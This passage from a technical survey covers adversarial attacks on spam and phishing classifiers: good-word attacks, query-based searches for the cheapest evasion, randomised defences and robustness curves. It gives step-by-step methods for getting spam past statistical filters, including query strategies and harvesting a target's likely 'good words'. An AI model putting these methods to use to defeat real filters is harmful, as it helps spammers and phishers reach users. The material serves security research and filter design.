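For example, suppose the filter is the one from the previous section, with a bias of −1.4, and the legitimate message contains "thanks" and "report". Removing both words leaves an empty message that scores −1.4. Adding "now" (0.3) raises the score to −1.1, "click" (0.5) raises it to −0.6, and "offer" (0.7) raises it to 0.1, so the filter blocks the message. The attacker hasn't seen any of these numbers but now has a barely delivered message, scoring −0.6, and a barely blocked one, scoring 0.1.

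The First-N attack uses only the barely blocked message. The attacker adds one dictionary word to it, sends it, and puts the word on the list if the message gets through. The attacker repeats this with other dictionary words, each added to the original barely blocked message, until the list contains N words. In the example, "regards" (−0.5) lowers the score to −0.4, so it goes on the list, as would any word with a weight of −0.1 or below.

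First-N finds good words but doesn't show which are the strongest. The Best-N attack ranks them by weighing them against bad words, in the following steps:

1. The attacker adds every dictionary word in turn to the barely blocked message, which gives a list of good words.
2. The attacker adds every dictionary word in turn to the barely delivered message. The ones that cause the filter to block it are bad words.
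3. The attacker adds one of the bad words to the barely blocked message, and then tries each good word in combination with it. A good word that still gets the message through must be stronger than the bad word.
4. If fewer than N words have proved strong enough so far, the attacker keeps all of them and continues searching among the weaker ones. Otherwise, the attacker discards the weaker ones.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 with other bad words until N words remain. If ten bad words in a row make no difference, the attacker fills the remaining places with random choices from the good words still under consideration.

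Suppose an attacker wants the two best words in the example. Adding "pills" (0.9) to the barely blocked message raises its score to 1.0, and of the four good words, only "thanks" (−1.1) then gets the message through. Suppose the vocabulary also contains "deal" (0.65). Using it instead of "pills" gives a score of 0.75, which "report" (−0.8) can overcome but "Tuesday" (−0.6) and "regards" (−0.5) cannot. The two best words are therefore "thanks" and "report". Testing with "free" (1.6) would have wasted queries, because none of the good words is strong enough to cancel it.

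Both attacks can fail. FindWitness may stop at a word with a very large weight, leaving the blocked message so far above the boundary that few good words are strong enough to bring it back below. Lowd and Meek found this was rare, and the attacker can start again with a different pair of messages. Best-N also can't rank anything if every bad word is stronger than every good word, but its list is still no worse than First-N's.

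### Fewer words or fewer queries

Lowd and Meek ran each attack 100 times against each filter, using the same 23,000-word dictionary and collecting lists of 100 to 5,000 words. The table compares the most effective attack of each type by the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maxent: words | Maxent: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
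| Passive (best frequency-ratio list) | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

A few thousand queries greatly reduced the number of words needed, especially against the maxent filter, where it fell from 149 to 20. Best-N needed 11 fewer words per message than First-N, but almost 65,000 more queries. Most of these extra queries are unavoidable in the method as described, because steps 1 and 2 of Best-N test the whole dictionary twice, which takes about 46,000 queries before any ranking begins. Lowd and Meek suggest testing only the words with the highest and lowest frequency ratios, which would miss a few of the best words but avoid many wasted queries.

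The number of queries First-N needed varied widely between runs. In more than 60% of runs, the attacker found 100 good words in under 1,000 queries, so a minority of runs must have taken many more than the average. These were probably the runs where FindWitness left the blocked message some distance above the boundary. Fewer words pass the test from there, but those that do are stronger.

Whether the queries are worth sending depends on how much mail the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for a word list that gets 10 million messages delivered, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The number of queries would hardly have deterred anyone targeting a provider the size of Hotmail. The attacker can also test many words at once, so the attack need not take long. These query counts are for building a list that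 works for spam in general. Finding the smallest change that disguises one particular message is a separate problem, which Lowd and Meek treated in another paper.

### Why the more accurate filter needed fewer words

The maxent filter caught more unaltered spam than naive Bayes, but an active attacker needed only about a third as many words to defeat it. Even the crude First-N attack needed only 20 words against maxent, while the Best-N attack, which takes many more queries to the filter, needed 29 against naive Bayes.

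The average good feature was about equally strong in the two filters, with a weight of −0.023 in maxent and −0.024 in naive Bayes. But the maxent filter had many more features with very large weights, and its strongest good feature was almost five times as strong as the strongest one in naive Bayes. An active attacker can find these exceptional words, but a passive attacker mostly misses them, which is consistent with the passive attacks working slightly better against naive Bayes.

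The way the two filters learn probably explains some of this. Naive Bayes double-counts words that tend to occur together, so an obvious spam message scores far above the boundary relative to what any one word contributes. Maxent training can rely on fewer informative words, which makes the filter more accurate on ordinary mail but also lets a spammer who discovers a few of those words cancel most of the evidence against a message.

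Lowd and Meek tried to counter these attacks with stronger regularisation. Their maxent training assumed that the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, and they lowered its variance from 0.1 to 0.01, which makes the penalty on large weights ten times as heavy. Each attack then required 60% to 100% more words. Based on the figures in the table, that would be 32 to 40 words for First-N and about 14 to 18 for Best-N. The attacks also needed more queries, but never more than three times as many.

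The filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected an even smaller variance to give more protection but reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. They had chosen a variance of 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on ordinary mail. Choosing a setting this way can leave a filter more exposed than necessary, because the comparison includes no messages that a spammer has altered in response to the filter.

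### From estimated word counts to delivered spam

All the word counts so far are estimates. Lowd and Meek took the typical weight of the words on a list and calculated how many such words add up to −1. They did not add 112 words to actual messages and count how many got through. They also describe their method as using the average weight, but refer to the median in their results. The difference could matter especially for the maxent filter, because a few very strong words would raise a list's average strength without changing its median much.

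An experiment on retraining began with a test of the active attacks on actual messages. Words chosen at random from lists of 1,000 good words were added to each blocked spam message until it got through or 100 words had been added. Against naive Bayes, the First-N list reduced the amount of blocked spam by 62.5% and the Best-N list reduced it by 87.2%. Against maxent, the more accurate filter, the reductions were 99.8% and 99.9%, so almost every spam message it had caught could get past it with at most 100 extra words.

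These results agree reasonably well with the estimates. By the estimate, 59 words should be enough to get half the spam through, and with 100 words slightly more than half got through. The agreement can't be exact, because the words in a list of 1,000 are weaker on average than those in a list of 100. The passive attacks had no equivalent test, so the figures of 112 and 149 are calculated only.

A count based on the median message is also a poor guide to the messages at either end. A spam message that barely exceeds the threshold may need only one good word. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes a later attack on a naive Bayes filter in which adding a single word reduced accuracy significantly, perhaps partly for this reason. The most blatant spam needs far more words than the median message. Against naive Bayes, getting nearly all of the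 blocked messages delivered, rather than half, took well over 59 words, since more than a third were still blocked after 100 words from the First-N list.

### The same words against other filters

A year before Lowd and Meek, Wittel and Wu tested passive attacks on SpamBayes and another free filter, CRM114, with very different results. They started from a short advertisement for spyware removal that both filters recognised as spam. They added between 10 and 400 random words to it, producing 1,000 versions for each length. One set used words from a dictionary, and the other used words from a list of common English words, after Wittel and Wu had removed some that looked typical of spam.

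CRM114 caught every version. Adding common words pushed its scores further towards spam, and the effect increased with the number of words. Wittel and Wu suggested that the added text contained sequences of words that CRM114 associated with spam. If so, a good word can still form part of a spammy sequence, which makes a list of good words less useful against filters that score sequences.

SpamBayes was much easier to fool. It gives one of three verdicts, "spam", "ham" (legitimate) or "unsure". With 50 common words added, it still classified none of the 1,000 messages as legitimate, but it was unsure about 984 of them. With 100 words, it classified 943 as legitimate, and with 200 it passed all of them. Dictionary words needed about four times the length to have a similar effect. Adding the original advertisement to the training data helped only a little, as 735 messages still passed with 100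 common words. (In his review of this work, Graham-Cumming says that 50 common words were enough to get past SpamBayes, which is true only if "unsure" counts as getting past.)

The developers of SpamBayes were surprised. A message in the thread *Keep getting subborn spam with random words* (2004) explains that the filter ignores any token whose estimated probability of indicating spam is between 0.4 and 0.6. Most common words should fall in this range, so Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, repeated the experiment, first with similar public collections of mail and then with his own mail. The table shows how many of the 1,000 messages SpamBayes classified as legitimate.

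| Words added | Wittel and Wu, dictionary words | Wittel and Wu, common words | Meyer, public mail, common words | Meyer, own mail, common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 943 | 781 | 0 |
| 200 | 269 | 1,000 | 986 | 0 |
| 400 | 858 | 1,000 | 975 | 0 |

The attack worked about as well on public mail as Wittel and Wu had reported, but on Meyer's own mail, none of the 21,000 altered messages passed as legitimate under any of the three ways he selected messages for training. Many did become "unsure", including 827 of the 1,000 messages with 400 added words when he trained on every message. Under the other two training methods, going from 50 added words to 400 made SpamBayes classify more messages as spam.

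The developers had several explanations for the difference. Pitt (2004) argued that 3,000 legitimate messages from a public collection probably contain many more common words than one person's usual mail. Epler (2004) looked up the 100 most common English words in his own SpamBayes database and found that some were strong signs of spam, while few were more than slightly typical of legitimate mail. Meyer and Pitt also objected that the test message had almost no headers, although SpamBayes relies on them a good deal.

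Wittel and Wu left the headers out. According to the conference notes on the Apache wiki, one of them explained that the spam and the legitimate mail came from different collections and had passed through different servers, so the filter could have told them apart by the server names alone. This was a fair reason, but leaving out the headers also removed evidence that an actual spammer would have had to overcome.

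Only some of the objections apply to Lowd and Meek's results. Their filters used header features, and their spam and legitimate mail came from the same users. But the filters were global, and Meyer's experiment suggests that a list of common words is most likely to work against global filters. His evidence comes from one advertisement and one person's mailbox, so it doesn't show how well personal filters resist the attack in general.

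In 2004, Graham-Cumming tested attacks on a personal filter, his own copy of POPFile. When he added random words to a short spam message, the filter delivered only 0.04% of the altered messages. He then tried an active attack, sending 10,000 versions with different random words and using web bugs to learn which ones arrived. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the results and used it to identify a small set of words that would get spam through. He considered this attack impractical because it took 10,000 messages to reach a single user and would fail if the user's email program didn't load remote images.

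An easier method was to look for the recipient's good words online. In the mailing-list post *spam classification breaker* (2004), Graham-Cumming described collecting the uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the web. About 40% of them were what he called "pure ham" to his filter. He found the method less effective than sending 10,000 test messages, but practical. It undermines Paul Graham's argument that spammers had no way of finding such words, because the programs they already used to collect addresses from web pages could also have saved a few words from each page.

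## How hard is it to find the cheapest evasion by querying the filter?

First-N and Best-N produce lists of good words that work on spam in general. They don't delete words or look for the smallest change that gets a particular message past the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek ask how many queries an attacker who knows none of the weights needs to find that change, or one nearly as small.

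### What the attacker has to find

The attacker starts with a base message, which is the spam as they would ideally send it. The cost of any other message is the sum of its feature changes from the base message, with the size of each change multiplied by that feature's cost. The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the lowest cost of any message that the filter delivers. If features are 0 or 1 and every feature's cost is 1, a message's cost is the number of insertions and deletions, and the MAC is the minimum number of changes that an attacker who knew the filter's weights could calculate.

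The attacker also has one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and can query any combination of features. Adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE) is the problem of finding a delivered message whose cost equals the MAC. Lowd and Meek call a class of filters ACRE learnable if some method always solves this with a number of queries that is polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the description of the filter and the two messages. Polynomial means that the number grows no faster than some fixed power, such as n² or n³, whereas 2ⁿ would be hopeless for any real vocabulary. If the method guarantees only a cost of at most k times the MAC, the class is ACRE k-learnable. (Here k is a ratio of costs, not a number of changes.)

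The attacker needs to find only one good message, which requires much less information than recovering all the weights. With 0-or-1 features, Lowd and Meek show that finding even the sign of every weight can be intractable. Suppose a filter has a bias of −5, three tokens with weights of 2, 4 and 6, and a fourth with a weight of 0.5. Without the fourth token, the score is always odd, so adding 0.5 never carries it across zero, and no query can reveal whether that token is good or bad. If the bias were −6, the fourth token would matter, because 2 and 4 add up to exactly 6. Deciding whether a token matters therefore involves checking whether some subset of the other weights adds up to a given number, which is an NP-complete problem. But a token that never affects a verdict can't help the attacker, who therefore doesn't need to know the sign of its weight.

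### When features can take any value

The problem is easier if features are continuous. The attacker then needs to change only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost, because no other change lowers the score more for the same cost.

The attacker has to find that feature without seeing the weights. Lowd and Meek's method measures them one at a time:

1. The attacker uses FindWitness to get two messages that differ in a single feature but receive different verdicts. The size of this feature's weight becomes the unit of measurement.
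2. By repeatedly halving the range of values for this feature, the attacker finds a delivered message that scores almost exactly zero. Moving the feature one more unit in the safe direction gives a message that scores about −1.
3. For every other feature, the attacker increases or decreases its value until the filter blocks the message, doubling the step each time and then halving the range to locate the crossing point. This is a line search. If the crossing takes a change of 4 units, the weight is 1/4.
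4. The attacker picks the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost and does a final line search from the base message.

Suppose one feature must change by 4 units to cross the filter's boundary and another by 0.5, which gives relative weights of 0.25 and 2. If changing them costs 1 and 10 per unit, their weight-to-cost ratios are 0.25 and 0.2, so the first feature is the better choice despite its lower weight. Halving a range ten times narrows it by a factor of about 1,000, so the attacker can estimate each weight with a modest number of queries. The attacker can bring the final cost as close to the minimal adversarial cost (MAC) as they like. In Lowd and Meek's terms, linear filters with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable for any small ε.

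### Dropping changes and swapping two for one

Line search doesn't work if a token can only be present or absent. For this case, with equal costs, Lowd and Meek use a method that never estimates a weight. The attacker begins with the delivered message and treats it as a list of changes to the spam, deleting all the spam's words and inserting all the legitimate ones. This gets past the filter but leaves nothing of the advertisement. The attacker then repeats two steps:

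- Undo each change in turn, and leave it undone if the filter still delivers the message.
- Take two of the remaining changes and replace them with a single change not currently on the list, and keep the replacement if the filter still delivers the message. Try this for every pair and every possible replacement.

The search ends when neither step shortens the list. Each success removes one change, so it must end eventually.

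In the earlier example, the spam contains "free", "pills", "offer", "click" and "now" and has a margin of 2.6. Suppose the attacker's legitimate message contains "report", "Tuesday" and "regards". The search could go as follows, although the attacker would see only the verdicts, not the gains.

| Step | Changes left | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the legitimate message | 8 | 5.9 |
| Restore "free", "pills" and "offer" | 5 | 2.7 |
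| Delete "free" instead of "click" and "now" | 4 | 3.5 |
| Insert "thanks" instead of "report" and "Tuesday" | 3 | 3.2 |
| Remove "regards" | 2 | 2.7 |

Undoing changes alone would have left the attacker with five, because removing any one of them brings the total below 2.6. The swaps reduce the list to two changes, deleting "free" and inserting "thanks", which is the true minimum.

### Why the search ends within twice the minimum

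Suppose the search has stopped with a list Y, and the shortest possible list, X, is less than half as long. Assume for now that X and Y have no changes in common, and write |X| for the number of changes in X.

The changes in X have a total gain of at least the margin m, so the best of them gains at least m/|X|. Every change in Y has a positive gain, or the attacker would have undone it. Removing any one change from Y brings Y's total gain below m, because otherwise the attacker could have shortened the list.

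Y has more than 2|X| changes, so we can leave one out and arrange 2|X| of the others in |X| pairs. Together these pairs gain less than m, so at least one gains less than m/|X|. Replacing that pair with the best change in X would increase the total gain and shorten the list by one. The filter would still deliver the message, so the search would have made this swap instead of stopping.

If X and Y share some changes, we can set these aside, subtract their gains from m, and apply the same argument to the rest, since Y still has more than twice as many remaining changes as X. Linear filters with 0-or-1 features are therefore ACRE 2-learnable when all changes cost the same, but the proof doesn't cover unequal costs.

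The search can get stuck close to this limit. Suppose the margin is 19 and the best evasion uses ten changes that each gain 1.9. An attacker who has found 19 changes that each gain 1 can't drop any of them, and replacing two with one of the stronger changes reduces the total to 18.9, so the filter blocks the message.

### The search against the Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek tested the method on the same naive Bayes and maxent filters as in their good-word experiments. The attacker could use one of three word lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 random English words that the filter had features for. They ran the search 1,000 times for each filter and list, starting each time from one legitimate and one spam message.

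They also made the search faster without losing the guarantee. The attacker remembers which changes have proved useless. The attacker also groups the current changes into pairs instead of trying every combination, which works because at least one pair must be average or worse. The table gives the results, with the size of each evasion counted in words added or disguised.

| Filter and word list | Median cost | Highest cost | Median ratio to optimum | Median queries | Most queries |
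|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 723 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common | 34 | 761 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random | 31 | 759 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maxent, dictionary | 10 | 49 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maxent, common | 12 | 72 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maxent, random | 12 | 64 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The search usually came within 17% of the optimum. Its worst result for every filter and word list was 1.5 times the optimum, which would fit a run that ended with three changes when two were enough. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maxent runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the verdict, probably because features outside the message body decided it. Lowd and Meek expected that an attacker could get around this by adjusting the subject line or starting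 from another pair of messages.

The ratios seem to compare each result with the best possible result for the same word list, so they don't measure how many more changes the attacker needs with a shorter list. Lowd and Meek's conference poster describes the reduced lists as almost as good. This is accurate for maxent, where the median rose from 10 changes to 12. It is less accurate for naive Bayes, where the median rose from 23 to 31 or 34, although the attacker used about 90% fewer queries.

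The search is inefficient for a bulk spammer. With the dictionary, the median search took more than 100,000 queries to disguise one message. Best-N needs fewer than 70,000 queries to produce a list that works on many messages, and the number of changes per message is similar. The comparison is rough because the messages may have had different margins. Lowd and Meek designed the search to be easy to analyse, and said that domain knowledge could greatly reduce the number of queries.

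### Beyond a single linear filter

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010; journal version 2012) extended the continuous case to a much larger family of filters. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the messages it blocks or the messages it delivers form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. This family includes linear filters, as well as combinations of linear filters that block a message only if every one of them blocks it.

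If the blocked set is convex, the attacker can find the approximate MAC by testing one cost C at a time. The messages that cost at most C form a diamond around the base message. With n features, the diamond has 2n corners, each of which changes only one feature. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity means it also blocks everything inside the diamond, so the MAC must be higher than C. If it delivers any corner, the attacker has an evasion that costs C. Repeating the test with different values of C narrows the range that contains the MAC. With 1,000 features and a starting range that spans a factor of 1,000, getting within 10% of the MAC takes seven rounds, or at most 14,000 queries.

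Nelson and colleagues called the problem near-optimal evasion. They thought "reverse engineering" was the wrong name because the attacker never learns the filter's boundary. Learning the boundary could take exponentially many queries for a general convex set. A more elaborate version of their method needs asymptotically fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's line searches, even for linear filters.

If the delivered messages form the convex set instead, their method takes on the order of n⁵ queries for n features. This is polynomial, but 1,000 features would require about 10¹⁵ queries, so the attack is mainly theoretical.

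The hardness results depend on how one measures the size of the change to the message. Suppose the blocked set is convex and the change is measured as the straight-line distance from the base message. With 100 features, any method then needs more than 10³⁷ queries in the worst case to guarantee finding a change within 10% of the smallest one that evades the filter. This gives a spam filter little protection, because the more natural measure for email is the sum of the changes to individual words, and the attack is efficient under that measure.

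The diamond search also assumes continuous features. With 0-or-1 features, the drop-and-swap method can fail against even two linear filters if a message only has to pass one of them. Suppose the attacker has found 100 weak changes that together get past one filter, while two strong changes would get past the other. Swapping two weak changes for one strong one gets past neither, so the search stops at 100 changes.

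An attacker could get around this by attacking the filters separately, but no method is efficient in the worst case. A linear filter's weights can be chosen so that it passes exactly one message. Combining two such filters gives a system that delivers only two messages, one known to the attacker and one that may be much closer to the spam. Lowd and Meek use a classifier like this to show that some evasion problems need exponentially many queries, since without a lucky guess the attacker must search through the possible messages to find the second one. The classifier would be useless as a spam filter, though, because it would block almost all legitimate mail.

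Stevens and Lowd (2013) studied unions and intersections of this kind in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*. Lowd writes in *Research*, a summary of his own work, that the results show non-linear classifiers can be vulnerable to similar attacks. Combining linear filters may make the search harder, but a defender can't assume that it will.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, point out that an attacker can use a filter's verdicts as training labels. If the defender's type of filter can be learned efficiently from examples, the attacker can learn a close copy in the same way. They take this to show that reverse engineering is easy in practice.

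I think that goes a little too far.

The attacker's copy of the filter is accurate on ordinary mail, but it may misclassify an evading message, which is unusual by design. It is also a strong assumption that the attacker can efficiently learn a filter that combines linear classifiers. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gives the first algorithm that learns even an intersection of two linear classifiers from arbitrary examples in less than exponential time, and its running time is still far from polynomial. However, a defender who has trained a combined filter must have used some practical method, and the attacker can try the same one.

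### Limiting what the attacker learns

All these results assume that the attacker can query any combination of features and get a reliable answer. Nelson and colleagues note that in practice the attacker may not know all the features, may see only some of the verdicts, and has to write an actual email that produces the intended feature values.

A provider could also cap the number of queries. A limit of a few thousand test messages would stop most of the searches in the table, although First-N often needs fewer. The queries may also be conspicuous. Nelson and colleagues note that starting every test from the message the attacker wants to send makes the attacker's intentions much easier to infer. Retraining the filter during the search might help too, but Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of the current filter would be useful against a later version.

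An attacker can largely overcome random verdicts by repeating each test. If a filter reverses one verdict in ten at random, an attacker who sends each test message five times and takes the majority verdict will be wrong less than 1% of the time. With 25 copies, the majority is wrong about once in six million tests, so a search of 261,000 tests would probably produce no wrong answers. If identical copies always receive the same verdict, the attacker can add a different neutral word to each. Sending 25 copies makes the search 25 times as long, but random verdicts harm the defender more, because the filter now delivers a tenth of the unaltered spam it would have caught and blocks a tenth of the legitimate mail it would have delivered.

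Randomising the threshold could even help the attacker. With a fixed threshold, adding a good word to a blocked message often leaves the verdict unchanged, so the attacker doesn't learn how strong the word is. If the threshold varies, the share of copies of a message that get through rises as its spam score falls, so an attacker who sends enough copies can estimate each word's strength.

Vorobeychik and Li analyse a different kind of randomness, in which the defender trains several filters and picks one at random for each message. With two filters, even an attacker who sees unlimited verdicts can't copy the system perfectly. The copy's error rate is

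Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

where Δ is the share of mail on which the filters disagree and p is the probability of using the first one. If they disagree on 6% of messages and the defender uses each half the time, the attacker's copy is wrong 3% of the time. Two accurate filters can't disagree often, so the defender gets much protection only by using a filter that makes many mistakes.

Vorobeychik and Li tested this on email from Enron by training two filters on separate halves of the features and choosing between them at random. This made the filters harder to copy, but the advantage faded with more training data, as the filters became more accurate and probably more alike. In their theoretical models, choosing between the filters with equal probability was best against targeted attacks, while always using the more accurate filter was typically best against indiscriminate attacks, which bulk spam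 resembles more closely.

A spammer may not need an accurate copy of the filter. If the defender uses two filters equally often, a message that gets past one of them arrives half the time, and the spammer can send it again.

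## How fast does detection fall as the attacker's budget grows?

The minimum number of changes measures how hard it is to disguise one message. To judge a whole filter, researchers let the attacker change up to a given number of features in every spam message, measure how much spam the filter still catches, and repeat with larger budgets. Plotting detection against the budget gives a robustness curve. An ordinary accuracy test gives only the first point on this curve, where the budget is zero.

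### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose two filters each catch 98 of 100 spam messages. To get the caught messages past filter A, an attacker must make two token changes in half of them and twelve in each of the rest. Getting them past filter B takes seven changes per message.

| Budget | Caught by filter A | Caught by filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 98 |
| 5 | 49 | 98 |
| 10 | 49 | 0 |
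| 12 | 0 | 0 |

The filters are equally accurate, and the minimum number of changes needed to evade them averages seven for both. But Filter B is much better against a spammer who can change five words and much worse against one who can change ten. To choose between them, a designer needs to know how many changes spammers can make in practice.

Curves also cross in practice. Biggio and colleagues compared two settings of a network intrusion detector that an attacker could poison. The setting that performed slightly better without an attack performed worse once malicious samples made up about 1% of the training data.

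If the threshold is fixed and the attacker always makes the best available changes, the robustness curve follows directly from the minimum number of changes for each message:

detection at budget K = (share of unaltered spam caught) × (share of caught spam that needs more than K changes)

Detection cannot rise as the budget grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make every change a smaller one allowed. When the budget increases from k − 1 to k changes, detection falls by the share of spam that needs exactly k changes to evade the filter.

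### Eight filters on the same mail

Biggio, Fumera and Roli's main spam experiment used TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. They trained on the first 10,000 emails in time order and tested on the next 10,000, so each filter classified mail that arrived after its training data, as it would in use.

The eight filters tested were SVM and logistic regression models with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. The words were chosen by information gain, which measures how much a word's presence or absence reveals about whether a message is spam. The simulated attacker knew every weight and altered every spam message in the test set, inserting or deleting up to n_max words in each, starting with the changes that lowered the spam score most.

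Their measure of detection covers a range of thresholds. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of spam caught (TP, for "true positive") against the false positive rate (FP), up to a false positive rate of 10%:

AUC₁₀% = ∫ TP(FP) dFP, for FP from 0 to 0.1

A perfect filter scores 0.1, and a filter that catches nothing at any of these thresholds scores zero. Dividing the area by 0.1 gives the average detection rate over the range, so an area of 0.09 means the filter catches 90% of spam on average.

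The attacker keeps making changes after a message's score falls below zero because the threshold can take a range of values. Lowering the score further can only help the attacker evade the filter, whatever the threshold, so one set of altered messages is the worst case for the whole range.

The eight filters performed almost equally well without an attack, but their detection fell at very different rates under attack. Logistic regression with 20,000 features was clearly the best at every budget, perhaps because it could spread its evidence over more words. Detection reached zero for every filter at between 30 and 50 token changes.

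Detection reaches zero only when every altered spam message gets past even a threshold that blocks a tenth of legitimate mail. The budget at which this happens therefore depends on the hardest spam message in the test set, and most of the detection may disappear at much smaller budgets. In Lowd and Meek's searches against their maxent filter, the hardest messages took about five or six times as many changes as the median one, although their mail and attacker were different.

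Averaging over the 10% range also overstates how much spam a filter in use would detect. An email provider would consider only thresholds that block less than 1% of legitimate mail, which make up a tenth of the range. Detection at these thresholds is normally lower than the average, so the curve for a filter in use would start lower and probably reach zero sooner. The experiment also used only one split of the mail, so small gaps between the curves could be due to the particular 20,000 messages used.

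### From counting changes to measuring cost

Researchers can also put the cost of the changes along the bottom of the curve instead of their number. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, gave each change a cost and proposed measures that would also suit a spam filter:

- The minimal evasion cost (MEC) is the lowest total cost of getting a detected item past the classifier. This is Lowd and Meek's minimal adversarial cost under another name, with limits on which changes the attacker can make.
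- The survival rate S(B) is the share of detected items whose minimal evasion cost is greater than B. If every change costs 1, this is the second factor in the formula for the robustness curve.
- The concentration index is the share of all changes, across the cheapest successful attacks, that fall on the k features that attackers change most often.

Their dataset contains 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing sites. Each site has 30 features, such as the age of its domain, the state of its security certificate and where its links lead. A feature is −1 if it looks like phishing, 0 if it is neutral and +1 if it looks legitimate. The attacker can only move features towards +1, which roughly corresponds to removing bad words from an email without adding good ones.

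The amount of budget a change uses reflects how long it takes. Moving a surface feature, such as the certificate or the page's links, up one step uses 1 unit, because a phisher could do it within a day. The same step for an infrastructure feature, such as traffic or domain age, uses 4 units, because it may take weeks.

Allagan and colleagues found the minimal evasion cost by trying altered versions of each site in order of increasing cost and stopping at the first one the classifier accepted. This gives the exact minimum even for classifiers where the effect of one change depends on the others. The search took a median of 0.3 seconds per site, with 30 features per site. A text filter has thousands of features, so an exhaustive search would be impractical unless the filter were linear.

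One study compared logistic regression with three methods that combine many decision trees, on 300 phishing sites that all four had detected. The attacker had a budget of up to 18 for each site.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Median evasion cost | Changes on the top three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 2 | 89% |
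| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 82% |

Detection fell steeply as the attacker's budget grew. The classifiers still detected between 22% and 28% of the sites at a budget of 2, but only 2% or 3% at a budget of 4. Limiting the attacker to 50 queries and a simpler search raised the share detected at a budget of 2 by at most 8 percentage points.

If attackers had spread their changes evenly over the 30 features, the top three would have received 10% of them. Logistic regression had the highest concentration, as expected, because its weights are the same for every site, so the best change for one site is usually among the best for others where it is still available. In 85% of the attacks on logistic regression, the recorded sequence started with the same feature, compared with 37% to 58% for the tree-based classifiers. In a spam filter, high concentration would mean that the same few words appear in most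 successful attacks.

The median of 2 is meaningful only on this cost scale. When Allagan and colleagues doubled the cost of surface changes, the median for gradient-boosted trees doubled to 4, while the three most frequently changed features stayed the same.

### How little the cost floor assumes

Why would a linear classifier and three more complicated ones have the same median? Allagan and colleagues answer with a "cost floor". Let c_min be the cost of the cheapest possible change, and suppose that a single change at that cost is enough to disguise a share α of the detected sites. Then

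P(MEC ≤ c_min) ≥ α

and if α is at least one half, the median cannot be higher than c_min. The proof takes one line. If one change of cost c_min disguises a site, its minimal evasion cost is c_min or less by definition.

This argument assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it applies to both linear filters and neural networks. But it holds only for classifiers whose share α is the same or larger, so Allagan and colleagues overstate it when they write that no classifier can raise the relevant part of the cost distribution above c_min unless the features or the costs change. If no single low-cost change could fool a classifier, its α would be zero and the bound would not constrain it.

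The minimum cost of a change doesn't explain the median of 2, either. That minimum is 1, and only 31% of the detected sites could evade detection at that cost, so it determines the cost for those sites but not for the rest. The agreement between the four medians is an experimental result, probably due in part to the coarse scale. Costs are whole numbers and a typical attack takes one or two steps, so the median would not show moderate differences between classifiers.

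In the TREC experiment, the choice of learning algorithm affected how fast detection fell. With 20,000 features each, logistic regression lost detection more slowly than the SVM, although the attacker could make the same changes against both. Such differences can also be larger in text filters, because disguising a message usually takes more than one or two changes.

The median does not show how the classifiers differ, even on the phishing data. Allagan and colleagues retrained them on eight features, mostly ones that are slow to change, and in one version prevented the attacker from raising an infrastructure feature all the way to +1. Accuracy without an attack fell to between 87% and 90%. The attacker could still get every site past logistic regression, but could not get between 17% and 19% of sites past the tree-based classifiers within the maximum budget.

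The median was 2 for all four, because it leaves out sites that the attacker cannot disguise at all. The difference is visible in the survival curves for the tree-based classifiers, which level off at about 18% instead of falling to zero. Most of the attacks that needed few changes on this version improved the site's certificate. The sites that were still detected already had a certificate feature of +1, so the attacker could not improve it further.

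### Do neural filters lose detection more slowly?

A neural filter passes a message through several layers of learned calculations, so the effect of one word can depend on the words around it. It is hard to tell from recent tests whether this slows the fall in detection, because none of them compares neural and linear filters under the same number of optimal changes per message.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* attacked six neural email filters but no linear ones. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested neural filters for text messages alongside an SVM that uses individual words as features. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, made a few edits to spam text messages and checked whether one neural filter still caught them.

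| Study | Attacker's budget | How the attacker chooses changes | Non-neural filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Up to n_max insertions or deletions per message | Best possible, from the known weights | SVM, logistic regression |
| *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* | 3% of the words in the whole collection, or one added sentence | Word scores, mainly from one of the neural filters | None |
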